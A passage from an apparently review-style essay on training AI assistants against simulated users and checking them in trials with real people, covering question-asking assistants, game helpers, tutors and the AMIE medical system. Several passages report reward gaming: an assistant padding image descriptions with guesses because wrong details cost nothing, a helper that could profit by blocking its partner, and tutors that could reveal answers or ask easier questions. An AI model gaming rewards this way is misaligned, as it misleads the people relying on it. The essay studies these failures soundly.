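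The assistant trained with impatient users learned to write longer final descriptions, by about 130 words, and recovered slightly more details without asking anything (18.2%, compared with 14.8% for the untrained assistant). When users may stop answering, an assistant can get a higher reward by filling the description with guesses, because the reward counts correct details and subtracts nothing for invented ones. The guesses may have made the pictures worse. With patient simulated users, the two trained assistants recovered nearly the same share of details (76.4% and 78.2%), but across all the simulated tests the one trained with impatient users improved the images only about half as much. A reward that also penalised wrong details might have led to a different result.

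The simulated users' patience also didn't depend on the questions they were asked, whereas real people stopped about two questions sooner with one assistant than with the other. An assistant can't learn from such simulated users how to keep people interested or avoid tiring them.

A second experiment from the same month found a similar lack of benefit with a different kind of difficult user. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted random sentences from a simulated customer's replies before the assistant could read them. With 40% of sentences missing, an assistant that had practised with complete replies succeeded in 74.6% of booking tasks, compared with 74.8% for one that had practised with the damaged replies. On retail tasks, the figures were 41.2% and 39.2%. Telling the assistant that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a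 gap, but its success barely changed because it didn't recognise which missing facts mattered.

Bao and colleagues changed how the algorithm assigned credit when training on the damaged replies. Their method has the assistant keep a hidden note of the information it has and still needs, and compares turns from different conversations that reached the same point. This raised a small model's success on the booking tasks from 72.0% to 76.8%. The gain is smaller than the 6.1-point spread they found between three runs of a single set-up, so it needs repeating, and no people took part. Still, it suggests that making the simulated user realistically difficult may not help training if the algorithm can't identify which turn handled the difficulty well.

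### People who give hints

Simulated users don't always make a task easier than people do. In Qian and colleagues' small test with people, the assistants played two guessing games. In one, they had to work out what the user was thinking of, and in the other, they had to discover the hidden twist in a mysterious story. The simulated user could answer only yes, no or maybe.

The smaller of the two trained models guessed what the simulated user was thinking of in 61% of games, and what a person was thinking of in 78%. For the larger model, the figures were 56% and 78%. Over 41 games, these improvements amount to seven and nine more correct guesses. In the story game, the smaller model's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 out of 1.

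The people were five unpaid computer science PhD students who were told not to reveal the answers. They sometimes gave hints anyway. One told the assistant that an event "kind of happens in the past, but not that far", which gave it much more information than a plain "yes". Such hints in effect made the game easier, and Qian and colleagues call the test preliminary. It shows mainly that the simulated user was less forthcoming than the students, who wanted the assistant to win.

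When developers train an assistant to ask questions, they commonly tell the simulated user to withhold information until asked, so that the assistant can practise. Real people often offer the missing fact unprompted, or correct a bad result afterwards. An assistant that never asks therefore does better with real people than with simulated users, and asking gives less of an advantage.

### Questions for programmers, and pictures instead of questions

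A trial with a coding assistant may show this effect. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the assistant received a vague report of a software fault, on average 11 words long, while the simulated user had the full description of about 194 words. Unlike M R's group, Sun, Zhou and colleagues penalised some questions. The assistant lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would have sent the user to search through the code. It earned a bonus of 0.05 if the user could answer all its questions from the full description. It also earned rewards for finding the code responsible for the fault and for respecting the user's preferences, such as being asked one question at a time.

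Thirty-three people with programming experience then tried to fix 100 faults using the trained assistant, the model it was trained from, and GPT-5. The study planned 300 sessions.

| | Initial model | Trained | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 3.45 | 3.75 | 3.79 |
| Faults fixed | 70% | 71% | 85% |

Sessions with the higher-rated assistant didn't end with more faults fixed. With about 100 sessions per assistant, the margin of error for the difference in faults fixed is around 13 percentage points, so a moderate benefit or a moderate loss is possible. The 0.30-point difference in ratings is also uncertain. It would only just exceed its margin of error if individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point, and the true margin is probably wider because each person supplied about nine sessions.

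In simulation, training had raised the share of faults fixed from 29% to about 36%. The initial model's figure with people was much higher, at 70%. The 29% and 70% aren't strictly comparable, because automatic tests judged the simulated repairs and the figure for people appears to come from their questionnaires. But the participants could see the full description and even the correct repair, and they could ask for changes. When they saw either assistant going wrong, they could give it much of the information that the trained one had learned to ask for.

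A second reason for the lack of improvement is that an answer helps only if the assistant can use it. An image generator that is told the sky should be blue can usually make it blue. A coding assistant still has to fix the bug after the programmer answers, and Sun and colleagues had trained theirs only to find the relevant code. They offer this as one explanation for the gap between its performance and GPT-5's.

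The training penalty on questions only partly carried over to real people. The trained assistant asked at least one question in 98% of its sessions with people, and in 79% of cases they considered the number about right. But it asked more questions that took effort to answer than the other assistants did, although training had kept these close to zero with simulated users. The researchers attribute this partly to a gap between the effort a language model estimates and the effort a person feels. Some participants complained that the assistant's questions were too general or too many, and that it repeated itself when they couldn't give a detail it asked for.

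People can also show what they want by choosing. After finding that rewriting prompts helped so little, Vafa and colleagues built a system that shows the user several images, lets them pick the one closest to their goal, and repeats the process from there. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with simulated users picking the images. In a trial with people, it produced more than twice the improvement of rewriting prompts. The two methods differ in how people use them as well as in training, so an untrained system that offered images to choose from might have achieved part of the gain. Picking an image does let people recognise what they want without having to put it into words, which every question-asking assistant still requires.

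## Do the gains appear when the assistant acts alongside a person instead of talking?

A helper can also learn what someone wants by watching them work. If a person has outlined a house on the ground, a helper can start digging the foundation without asking. Researchers have trained such helpers with simulated people and then tested them with real people in building games, cooking games and virtual reality. The participants had fixed goals, so the researchers could count blocks, soups or clicks instead of relying on a judge. People could also do most of these tasks alone, so their results with and without the assistant can be compared. Most trials of conversational assistants lacked that comparison.

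### Helping to build a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained a helper for Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. They set up the task as an assistance game, a mathematical model in which a person and an assistant work towards the same goal but only the person knows what it is. Training looks for the assistant's policy that maximises

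J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ) ]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, hₜ is the person's action, aₜ is the assistant's action and θ is the goal. R is the reward that both players share, γ makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible goals and chance events. The assistant can't see θ, so it has to choose its actions from what has happened so far. Merely appearing helpful doesn't increase its reward, because the reward depends on θ and not on anyone's rating.

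In Minecraft, θ is the plan of a house, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Placing or removing a block correctly earns one point, and doing it wrongly loses one. If a block belongs in a certain place with probability p, putting it there earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only when the helper is more than 50% sure the block belongs there.

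A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, nearly all its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next move, and a separate planning procedure to compare possible actions using those predictions. They also tried rewarding the standard algorithm only for the helper's own blocks, which made learning slightly easier. But they warn that a helper rewarded this way could gain by stopping the person from building.

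### A simulated builder from 18 recordings

The helper needed a simulated builder to practise with. The researchers recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping. They then compared several ways of simulating a builder, including these three:

| Builder | Error in predicting people's moves | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
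|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no recordings | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation and planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| People | | 42% | 95% |

The builder trained without recordings was far too efficient. The builder that imitated people predicted their moves best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The third builder used the imitator to suggest plausible moves and planning to choose among them, and worked at about the same speed as people.

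Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a helper with each of eight simulated builders and tested each helper with all eight. Helpers trained with the combined builder generally did best, and those trained with reward-only builders did worst. This result supports using human data, although six of the eight test builders came from the same 18 recordings.

### Sixteen people and the finished helper

In simulation, the builder placed or removed 245 blocks when working alone and 179 with the trained helper, or 27% fewer. A comparison helper reduced the total by only four blocks. It had learned to predict a builder's moves from 10,000 simulated sessions and then to imitate the experienced player.

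Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the comparison helper, with the trained helper and with a human expert, in varying order. They could see the plan as a transparent outline, and nobody told them which helper they had.

People placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with the trained helper than alone. The test was one-sided with a 5% threshold, which is fairly lenient, and a sample of 16 is too small to estimate the size of the reduction precisely. Participants rated the comparison helper 1.7 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, the trained helper 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the trained helper in one place as "nearly as helpful" as the expert, which is generous, since its rating was about 60% of the way from the comparison helper's to the expert's. Participants were impressed that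 when they corrected a mistake by breaking one or two wrong blocks, the trained helper often removed the others itself.

The comparison with building alone is good evidence that the helper was useful. The comparison between the two helpers is harder to interpret because they differed both in learning algorithm and in whether they had practised with a simulated builder. No participant used a helper trained with a different simulated builder, so the evidence for using the 18 recordings comes only from simulation.

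### Does the simulated partner have to resemble people?

Researchers have argued over this question for years using a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup, and both earn the same points. A program can learn the game by playing with copies of itself, but it then tends to develop rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, it may always walk clockwise and collide with a partner who walks the other way.

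Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a partner with an imitation of human players. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, using some to build this imitation and the rest to build a second one for testing. Sixty people then each played with one of three partners. In three of the five kitchens, people with the partner trained on human data scored higher than those with a partner trained only with other programs. In the remaining two, they did about as well as people with the better of the other partners.

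The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the rigid partners, for instance by staying out of the way of one that always carried the soup along the same route. The simulated player couldn't adapt like that. If so, the gap shrank for the same reason as in Rieser and Lemon's trial of a music player, where the weaker policy did better with people than with simulated users.

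Carroll and colleagues also raised the possibility that their partner had benefited from variety and not from anything specifically human, since an imitation of people behaves less predictably than a program trained with copies of itself. They thought this unlikely. Two years later, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) showed how much variety could achieve without human data. They trained 32 programs separately and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. Their final partner practised with all 96, which differed in both skill and habits.

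In a trial with 114 people, teams with this partner served significantly more soups than teams with a partner trained on an imitation of people. Participants also preferred this partner, but that result was much less certain (p = 0.047). When the researchers left out the less skilled versions, the partner served fewer than half as many soups with an imitation of a human player, and it also did much worse with people.

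This shows that a partner can work well with people without learning from any, but human data may still be useful. The rival had practised with a single imitation of human players, which had learned from half of a collection of only five games per kitchen. Carroll and colleagues had collected about 16 per kitchen. Strouse and colleagues also used a separate imitation of human players to decide that 32 programs were enough, so human data still guided the design. Participants preferred the partner trained on human data to one trained in a group of 32 programs, although they served about as many soups with each.

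Variety and human data can also be combined. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a model that generates new partners by blending the strategies of existing ones. It found that this improved scores with real people, whether the existing partners were programs or humans.

Carroll and colleagues had also suggested adding variety by training a single partner in many different kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes a test of this with a program that played only with itself, in kitchens drawn from about 10¹⁷ possible layouts. People scored higher with it than with a partner trained with a varied group of programs in one kitchen. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied both the kitchens and the training partners.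 In their trial, 73 people played in two kitchens that were new to the resulting program. They scored higher with it than with five other programs, four of which had trained in those kitchens, and found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

The successful partners in the 2021, 2025 and 2026 trials learned without any human data, which is strong evidence that this game doesn't require it. But coordination may be unusually easy in this game, because both cooks see the whole kitchen and neither has to tell the other anything. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original game is inadequate for testing coordination with new partners, and introduces a version with several ingredients, changing recipes and a limited view. Scores with simulated partners can also overstate how well a program works with people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which involved 40 participants,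 programs generally scored lower with people than with other programs, even after training with varied and deliberately imperfect partners.

All the partners in Strouse's training group also shared the goal of serving as much soup as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of what happens when a person has a different goal. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, a player who disliked onions was making tomato soup. A partner trained by Strouse's method kept adding onions, which made the soup worthless. It could adapt to different ways of cooking but not to a person's preference for a different soup. A training group could include programs with different tastes, but somebody has to think of those tastes or learn them from people.

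### Fewer clicks, but no time saved

The assistant in *MARLUI* (Langerak, Christen and colleagues, 2022) is a toolbar for dressing a character in virtual reality. It had room for three of 15 items at a time, such as a red shirt or a blue backpack, and had to predict which ones the user would want next. The toolbar learned to help while a simulated user learned to operate it. The researchers used no recordings of people, but they did use published formulas for how long people take to find, choose and point at an item.

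Twelve people then used this toolbar, as well as an ordinary one with a fixed order and two that had learned from more than 3,000 recorded choices by six other people.

| Average per character | Fixed order | Trained on simulated users | Trained on people, first method | Trained on people, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 6.19 | 4.23 | 4.40 | 4.12 |
| Seconds | 12.6 | 12.76 | 12.8 | 11.80 |

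People needed nearly a third fewer clicks with the toolbar trained in simulation, but they were no faster. Dividing seconds by clicks gives about 3.0 seconds per click with this toolbar and 2.0 with the fixed one. Langerak and colleagues think people had learned where everything was in the fixed toolbar, whereas the simulated user gained nothing from familiarity. If that is right, the simulation left out the fixed toolbar's main advantage. The Minecraft trial also needs to be read with caution, because counting blocks doesn't measure any time people spend watching the helper and checking its work.

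The toolbar trained in simulation did about as well as the ones trained on human data, although 12 people are too few to establish that they were equal. Human data would have been easy to get here, since six people had supplied enough.

### When simulation predicted the result

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a helper in a simulated home. The helper watched someone start a task, such as setting the table, and then fetched what they would need. The researchers trained a small language model to infer the person's goal by rewarding it for guesses that made the observed actions likely. Unlike the others here, the model didn't practise with a simulated partner. Twelve people then did four tasks each. The table shows how much each model sped them up compared with working alone.

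| Model that inferred the goal | With a simulated person | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Small model, trained | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, no special training | 17.7% | 23.4% |

The match for the trained model is partly luck, since the margin of error with people is roughly 13 points. But the training clearly produced a model people could use, and the rest of the helper was the same in each case. The result for Gemini-3-Flash, a much larger Google model, suggests a general model can sometimes do this job without special training.

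### What is easier than in conversation

An assistant can learn from watching a builder place blocks without giving the builder extra work, since those blocks were necessary anyway. Answering the assistant's questions would take extra effort. Mistakes are also easier to notice and correct. The builder can easily see a wrong block, and the assistant learns something about the plan when the builder removes it, whereas a reader can easily miss a wrong claim in a fluent paragraph.

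People can also carry on if the helper is useless, which limits the harm from a badly trained one. But a helper can still block the way or spoil the soup, and in one of Carroll's kitchens neither cook could make soup alone.

The experiments fixed the goal by giving builders a plan to copy, and assistance games also assume that the goal, θ, never changes during the game. Someone designing their own house may change the plan after seeing the first wall, and an assistant trained on fixed plans could treat the change as a mistake. Such assumptions need to be tested with people even when a method has mathematical guarantees. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a person and an assistant who meet repeatedly can learn to work together efficiently, but its method specifies how both of them learn, and real people may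 not learn that way.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending assistance games to language models. A role-playing or fine-tuned simulator would act as the person, and an LLM judge would decide whether the assistant had completed the task. Suh and colleagues later tested a very similar setup, and people detectably preferred the trained assistant to the initial model only when the simulated user had learned from real messages. For programming, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a set of automated tests that the finished code must pass as the goal. The simulated user would not see some of the tests, so the assistant would get a higher reward for fixing faults that the user never noticed.

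## Have people learned more, or decided better, with assistants trained this way?

In the broadband trial of 2010, students connected more equipment correctly with the trained policy than with the other policy, but learned about as many technical terms with either. An assistant can help someone complete a task without teaching them anything. To find out whether people have learned more or decided better, researchers have to test their knowledge without help or check the choices they made.

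### Choosing what to practise next

Programs that choose a pupil's next exercise have the longest record of such tests. Their developers usually use a statistical model of a learner instead of a simulated user who talks. The model includes the probability that practising an item will teach it and, in the better versions, the probability that the pupil will later forget it. The developers estimate these probabilities from records of real pupils, and an algorithm then looks for the order of exercises that leaves the simulated pupil knowing the most.

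The psychologist Richard Atkinson used such a model in 1972 to teach German vocabulary. A word could be unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. Practice could make a word permanent from either of the other states, but a temporarily learned word could also slip back. The program always presented the word with the best chance of becoming permanent on that presentation. If u is the probability that a word is unlearned, t is the probability that it is temporarily learned, and a and b are the chances that one presentation makes it permanent from each of those states, then the chance is

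G = ua + tb

With the invented values a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, a completely new word scores 0.1. A word the learner has probably half learned, with u = 0.2 and t = 0.7, scores 0.02 + 0.28 = 0.30, so the program goes back to it.

Compared with learners who saw the words in random order, those who followed the program's order did 108% better and those who picked the words themselves did 53% better. Learners using the program's order therefore did about a third better than those who made their own choices, who are a more demanding comparison group than the random-order learners.

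By the end of 2018, researchers had run about 40 controlled experiments with real learners on policies of this kind. In 21 of them, the trained policy did better than every comparison policy, typically on a test of knowledge or on the time learners needed. Four more showed a benefit only for weaker learners, four had mixed results, ten showed no significant difference, and in one a comparison policy did better.

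Trained policies won 11 of the 14 experiments on vocabulary and similar pairs of facts, but they never beat every comparison when the task was to order topics that build on one another, as in arithmetic. Psychologists can model forgetting fairly well, but they have no comparable model of how practice with a number line prepares a child to add fractions. The comparisons were also often weak. Of 24 experiments that found some benefit, 17 compared the trained policy only with random order or with other policies that nobody had shown to be good.

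### The fractions tutor that won only in simulation

A tutoring program for fractions shows how a careful prediction can fail. Its developers had 155 activities for fourth and fifth graders, and records from more than 1,000 pupils who had worked through them in a partly random order. In their first experiment, they tested five policies for choosing activities and found no significant differences in test scores. The simulations had assumed that every pupil would do 40 problems. Pupils with a simple comparison policy did about 48, because it gave only the quickest type of activity, while those with the other policies averaged 28 or fewer.

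The developers corrected this before trying again by having the simulated pupils take as long over each problem as real pupils had in the records. They also tried each policy on several different models of a pupil, much like the cross-simulator tests of dialogue systems. The policy they chose gave the quickest problems first and skipped any whose skills the pupil had probably mastered. Its predicted gain over the comparison policy on a 16-point test ranged from 0.31 to 2.23 points, depending on the model, and was at least one point under most of them.

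The second experiment included 220 pupils. Those with the new policy averaged 7.97 points on the final test, and those with the comparison policy averaged 8.12. Pupils with the new policy improved slightly more from their starting scores, by 1.55 points compared with 1.32, but the difference wasn't significant.

The developers found a likely cause in the timing data. The "quick" problems had been quick because earlier pupils had reached them after plenty of practice. Pupils who started with them took much longer. Every model used times from the same records, so they all contained the same mistake, and their agreement gave the developers false confidence. The new pupils also differed from those in the records.

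### Doing without the model pupil

Developers can also estimate a new policy's results directly from old records, by giving more weight to the pupils who happened to receive the lessons that the new policy would have chosen. The method is called importance sampling. If πₙ and πₒ are the probabilities with which the new and old policies choose an activity, and Rᵢ is the result of pupil i, the estimate is

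V = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ, where wᵢ is the product of πₙ/πₒ over all the activities that pupil i received

Suppose the old program chose at random between two activities three times, and the new policy always makes one particular choice at each step. One pupil in eight will have received that sequence by chance. To estimate the new policy's results, those pupils get a weight of 8 and the rest get 0. With 2,000 pupils, about 250 count towards the estimate. With ten choices, only about two would. This method needs no assumptions about how children learn, but the number of matching pupils falls quickly as choices are added, so simulated pupils remain attractive for long courses.

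Mandel, Liu and colleagues, in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, chose a policy this way in 2014 and tried it on 2,000 real students. The policy improved the researchers' measure of achievement by 32% and did significantly better than both a random policy and one designed by an expert. But the measure was based on progress through the levels of a game, so the trial doesn't show that students knew more afterwards. A policy can also learn on the live course. *Reinforcement learning for the adaptive scheduling of educational activities* describes a scheduler that does this and needs no earlier course data. It did better than two simpler schedules when the researchers considered learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together.

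### Tutors that talk

A tutor based on a language model has to choose its words as well as the next exercise. A statistical model of forgetting can't generate replies to those words, so developers use language models to play the pupil. Rewarding the tutor when the pupil answers correctly creates a problem that writing assistants don't have, because the easiest way to get a correct answer from the pupil is to reveal it.

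Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained tutors by reinforcement learning in whole conversations with simulated students. Their reward combined the student's success at the problem with the quality of the teaching. A simplified version is

R = s + λp

Here s is the share of simulated students who solve the problem after the conversation, p is 1 if the tutor taught without giving the solution away and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much that teaching counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of students succeed when the tutor reveals the solution and 60% when it only asks guiding questions. Revealing the solution scores 0.95 and guiding scores 0.60 + λ, so the tutor learns to guide only if λ is greater than 0.35. The right value of λ can't be determined from the simulation, because it depends on how much real pupils remember from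 each kind of lesson.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found this trade-off in their own tutors, and report that small models trained this way matched large commercial ones on several measures of tutoring. But language models generated every student reply and every reward, and the researchers note that they had not validated the method with real students. They add that a proper test of learning would be given later and require pupils to apply what they had learned.

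A second method predicts only one student reply ahead. For *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), Scarlatos and colleagues collected several possible tutor replies at each point in a dialogue, some written by human tutors and some by language models. A model of the student predicted whether the student would answer correctly after each reply, and GPT-4o judged whether the reply followed good teaching practice. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to favor replies that scored well on both measures.

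Scarlatos and colleagues used a simulated student because they couldn't recruit enough real ones, and they say work with real students is highly important. Their trained tutor significantly raised the predicted chance of a correct next answer, and its teaching practice was about as good as GPT-4o's. But a correct next answer is a doubtful sign of learning, because a tutor can also get one by asking an easier question. Using GPT-4o as a judge guards against this to some extent.

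Later work has tried to make the simulated students more lifelike. *PEARL* (2026) separates what the simulated student understands from what it decides to do. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a separate simulator for each of 60 real learners of chess, English or mathematics. For chess, they first trained a model on 100,000 records from 100 players, then adapted a copy to each of 30 other players using 1,000 of that player's own records. The copies predicted the player's exact move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when it was told to play as the same person.

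Yang and colleagues then trained a chess tutor by reinforcement learning, using one of these simulators as the source of reward. Expert raters found the tutor more accurate, better at guiding and more personal than it was before this training. They also preferred it to a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student. Suh and colleagues got a similar result for writing, where practice with a simulator fitted to real people's messages produced the better assistant. But the chess experts judged the tutor's advice, and nobody measured whether players improved. Yang and colleagues present the experiment only as a proof of concept.

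The simulator's readiness to take advice could matter a great deal in a trial with learners. Yang and colleagues scored how well it responded to teaching by how often it switched to the recommended move after reading the tutor's advice. It switched 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4, and they count the higher figure as better. They rightly argue that a simulator that ignores advice can't help train a tutor. But a real player may misread or distrust an explanation, and a simulator that almost always accepts good advice gives the tutor little practice with such players. A fairer target would be the rate at which the player being simulated takes advice in real lessons.

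Researchers did not measure what real pupils learned from any of these three tutors. The same gap is common in the wider field. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of language-model tutors. Seventy-seven evaluated the quality of the teaching in some way, but only 34 reported any result for the learner or the task. Fourteen used simulated students. Evidence about what pupils remember later or can apply elsewhere was even scarcer.

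Studies with real learners suggest that language-model tutors can help, depending on how they teach and how learning is measured. The studies also show why researchers need to measure more than the conversation itself. In one study that Adak and colleagues describe, a scripted tutor run by two language models engaged learners more than reading did but produced no significant advantage in short-term learning.

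A proper test in schools is feasible. Adak and colleagues report a five-month high school trial by Chung and colleagues, in which pupils used a language-model tutor while a separate policy, trained by reinforcement learning, chose their practice problems. These pupils did better on a final exam, taken without help, than those who got the problems in a fixed order. The policy adjusted the difficulty to suit how pupils were doing but didn't control what the tutor said. So, like Atkinson's vocabulary program, the trial doesn't show whether practice with simulated pupils makes a better conversational teacher.

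### A doctor's interview, practised on simulated patients

The best-known medical example is AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, a Google research system that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. The original version, described in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), practised with a language model that played the patient. A third role, the critic, gave feedback, and AMIE tried the conversation again. The developers then fine-tuned AMIE on the improved conversations, so it learned by imitating them, whereas CollabLLM and Suh's experiment used reinforcement learning.

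The 2024 study tested AMIE with actors trained to play patients, in 149 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. Each actor consulted AMIE and a primary care doctor by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses and conversation were at least comparable with the doctors', and in some respects better. The doctors were at a disadvantage, since they rarely consult by text chat. The study also didn't compare AMIE with the initial model, so it can't show how training on simulated patients affected the results.

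Later versions of Google's AMIE have done well in similar tests. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE and 21 primary care doctors handled 100 multi-visit scenarios. Specialists found AMIE's reasoning about treatment no worse than the doctors' and its plans more precise. Palepu (2026) extended the system to video, again in simulated consultations (*AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*).

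An actor can reveal whether a system asks the right questions, but has no illness to worry about and no decision to make afterwards. These trials therefore can't show whether a patient would follow sensible advice, ignore it, or go to the emergency department anyway.

### Ninety-eight patients with real complaints

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults talked to it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and 98 of them then saw a clinician as planned. A doctor watched every conversation and could stop it.

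This version relied much less on simulated patients. It ran on Google's general Gemini 2.5 models with no medical fine-tuning, and the developers used simulated patient conversations and clinicians' comments to refine the system's instructions. Its results therefore provide little evidence about fine-tuning on simulated dialogues and none about reinforcement learning against simulated patients.

To check the diagnoses, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions read each patient's records eight weeks later and settled on the final diagnosis.

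| Position of the final diagnosis in AMIE's list | Patients |
|---|---|
| First | 55 of 98 (56%) |
| In the first three | 73 of 98 (75%) |
| In the first seven | 88 of 98 (90%) |

The study's abstract gives the 90% and 75% figures but not the 56%. A list of seven possibilities is a lenient test. The standard was also imperfect, because in 52 cases no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis and it rested on a clinician's opinion. The treating clinicians could read AMIE's conversation and its list before the visit, and some may have leaned towards its suggestions, which would make AMIE look more accurate than it was.

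Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians', without knowing whose they were. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. The clinicians had the advantage of an appointment with the patient, the medical records and AMIE's notes.

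Patients' ratings were good except on trust. Most patients rated the conversation favourably, and their attitudes towards AI improved after it, but fewer than half thought that AMIE would keep their information confidential, or that it appeared honest and trustworthy. On trust, real patients were consistently less positive than actors had been in the earlier studies. They also gave AMIE lower marks than did the doctors who read the same conversations. Actors have no private medical information to protect, so trials with them could easily have missed patients' lower trust.

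The study didn't measure patients' own decisions. Every patient had already decided to see a clinician, and staff had already screened out emergencies. Patients weren't shown AMIE's treatment plans, which went into the research files. The closest measure came from clinicians who had read AMIE's notes. In 25 of their 44 questionnaires, they said the conversation had definitely or probably changed what they did. The study didn't establish whether those changes were for the better.

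The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation. Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors made remarks to patients three times, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors corrected or added to as many as six conversations. Either figure is reassuring for a first trial, although an unsupervised system would not get those corrections.

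In October 2026, Google announced the study's publication in The Lancet under the headline *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The headline is stronger than the study's design supports. All the patients used AMIE, so there was no comparison group without it, and the evidence for better relationships comes from interviews with patients and clinicians.

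Random assignment would help to settle this. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces such a study with Included Health, an online care provider. Recruiting enough people need not be an obstacle, since Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a randomised study of several experimental symptom-interview agents with 13,917 participants. On that scale, researchers could compare versions of a model trained with and without simulated patients, and record whether people then sought the right kind of care.

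### When the model knows and the person still chooses badly

Such a trial would need to record what people do, because a system that answers well on its own may not help its user decide well. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not directly translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what they would do. Some used a language model and others used any source they liked. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and they did no better than the comparison group at identifying conditions or choosing what to do.

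Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with simulated users, and the simulated conversations did not predict these problems. No one trained an assistant in this experiment, so it isn't an example of training in simulation failing. But the result means that a developer who rewarded a medical assistant for the choices of similar simulated users could see a high score while real people chose no better than before.

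### Advice that learns from real decisions

An adviser can also learn from records of people's decisions, without a simulated decision-maker. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) trained policies that choose what kind of support to give a person facing a decision. Offline reinforcement learning uses only past interactions. Each record contains the situation, the support the person received and what happened next, and from these the algorithm learns which support tended to lead to better results in each situation.

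The researchers trained some policies to help people make correct decisions and others to help them learn about the subject, then had people use them. Support trained for accuracy consistently improved people's decisions. Learning was harder to improve and increased only in specific cases. As in tutoring, helping people decide correctly may not help them learn, since a person who simply accepts a correct recommendation may learn nothing from it.

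Records of real decisions have the advantage of already reflecting people's habits. Suppose an explanation helps only those who read it. A simulated decision-maker based on a language model processes every word of its input, so a policy trained with it may come to rely on long explanations. Real records would show that these explanations often made no difference. But the records cover only the kinds of support people have already received, whereas a simulated person can respond to something new.

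The trials of writing, picture and coding assistants didn't count correct decisions, so they don't show how often people decide correctly with advisers trained on simulated people. To compare the two kinds of training directly, researchers could train one adviser on the records and another on a simulator built from the same records, then randomly assign people to one or the other and count their correct decisions. A later round without an adviser would show what people had learned.

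## Does higher satisfaction mean better decisions?

Most trials with people used only one or two of the three kinds of measure. For each trial, the table compares the assistant trained or chosen using simulated users to the main alternative.

| Trial | What users said | Time and effort | Result by an outside standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TownInfo, hotels and restaurants | More tasks considered complete, no change in preference | Fewer turns | Not measured |
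| Broadband set-up | About the same | 11% less time | More correct connections |
| Music player for cars | Higher ratings | Slightly fewer turns, much shorter lists | No detectable change in driving |
| CollabLLM, writing | Slightly higher ratings, within the margin of error | About two minutes saved | Not measured |
| DiscoverLLM, writing | Slightly higher ratings, very small groups | Less time | Not measured |
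| Suh's trial, writing | Preferred in 58% of choices (fine-tuned simulator) or 51% (role-playing) | Not comparable, since everyone read both replies | Not measured |
| Matching a photograph | Not measured | Fewer questions and less time, but more words | Closer match |
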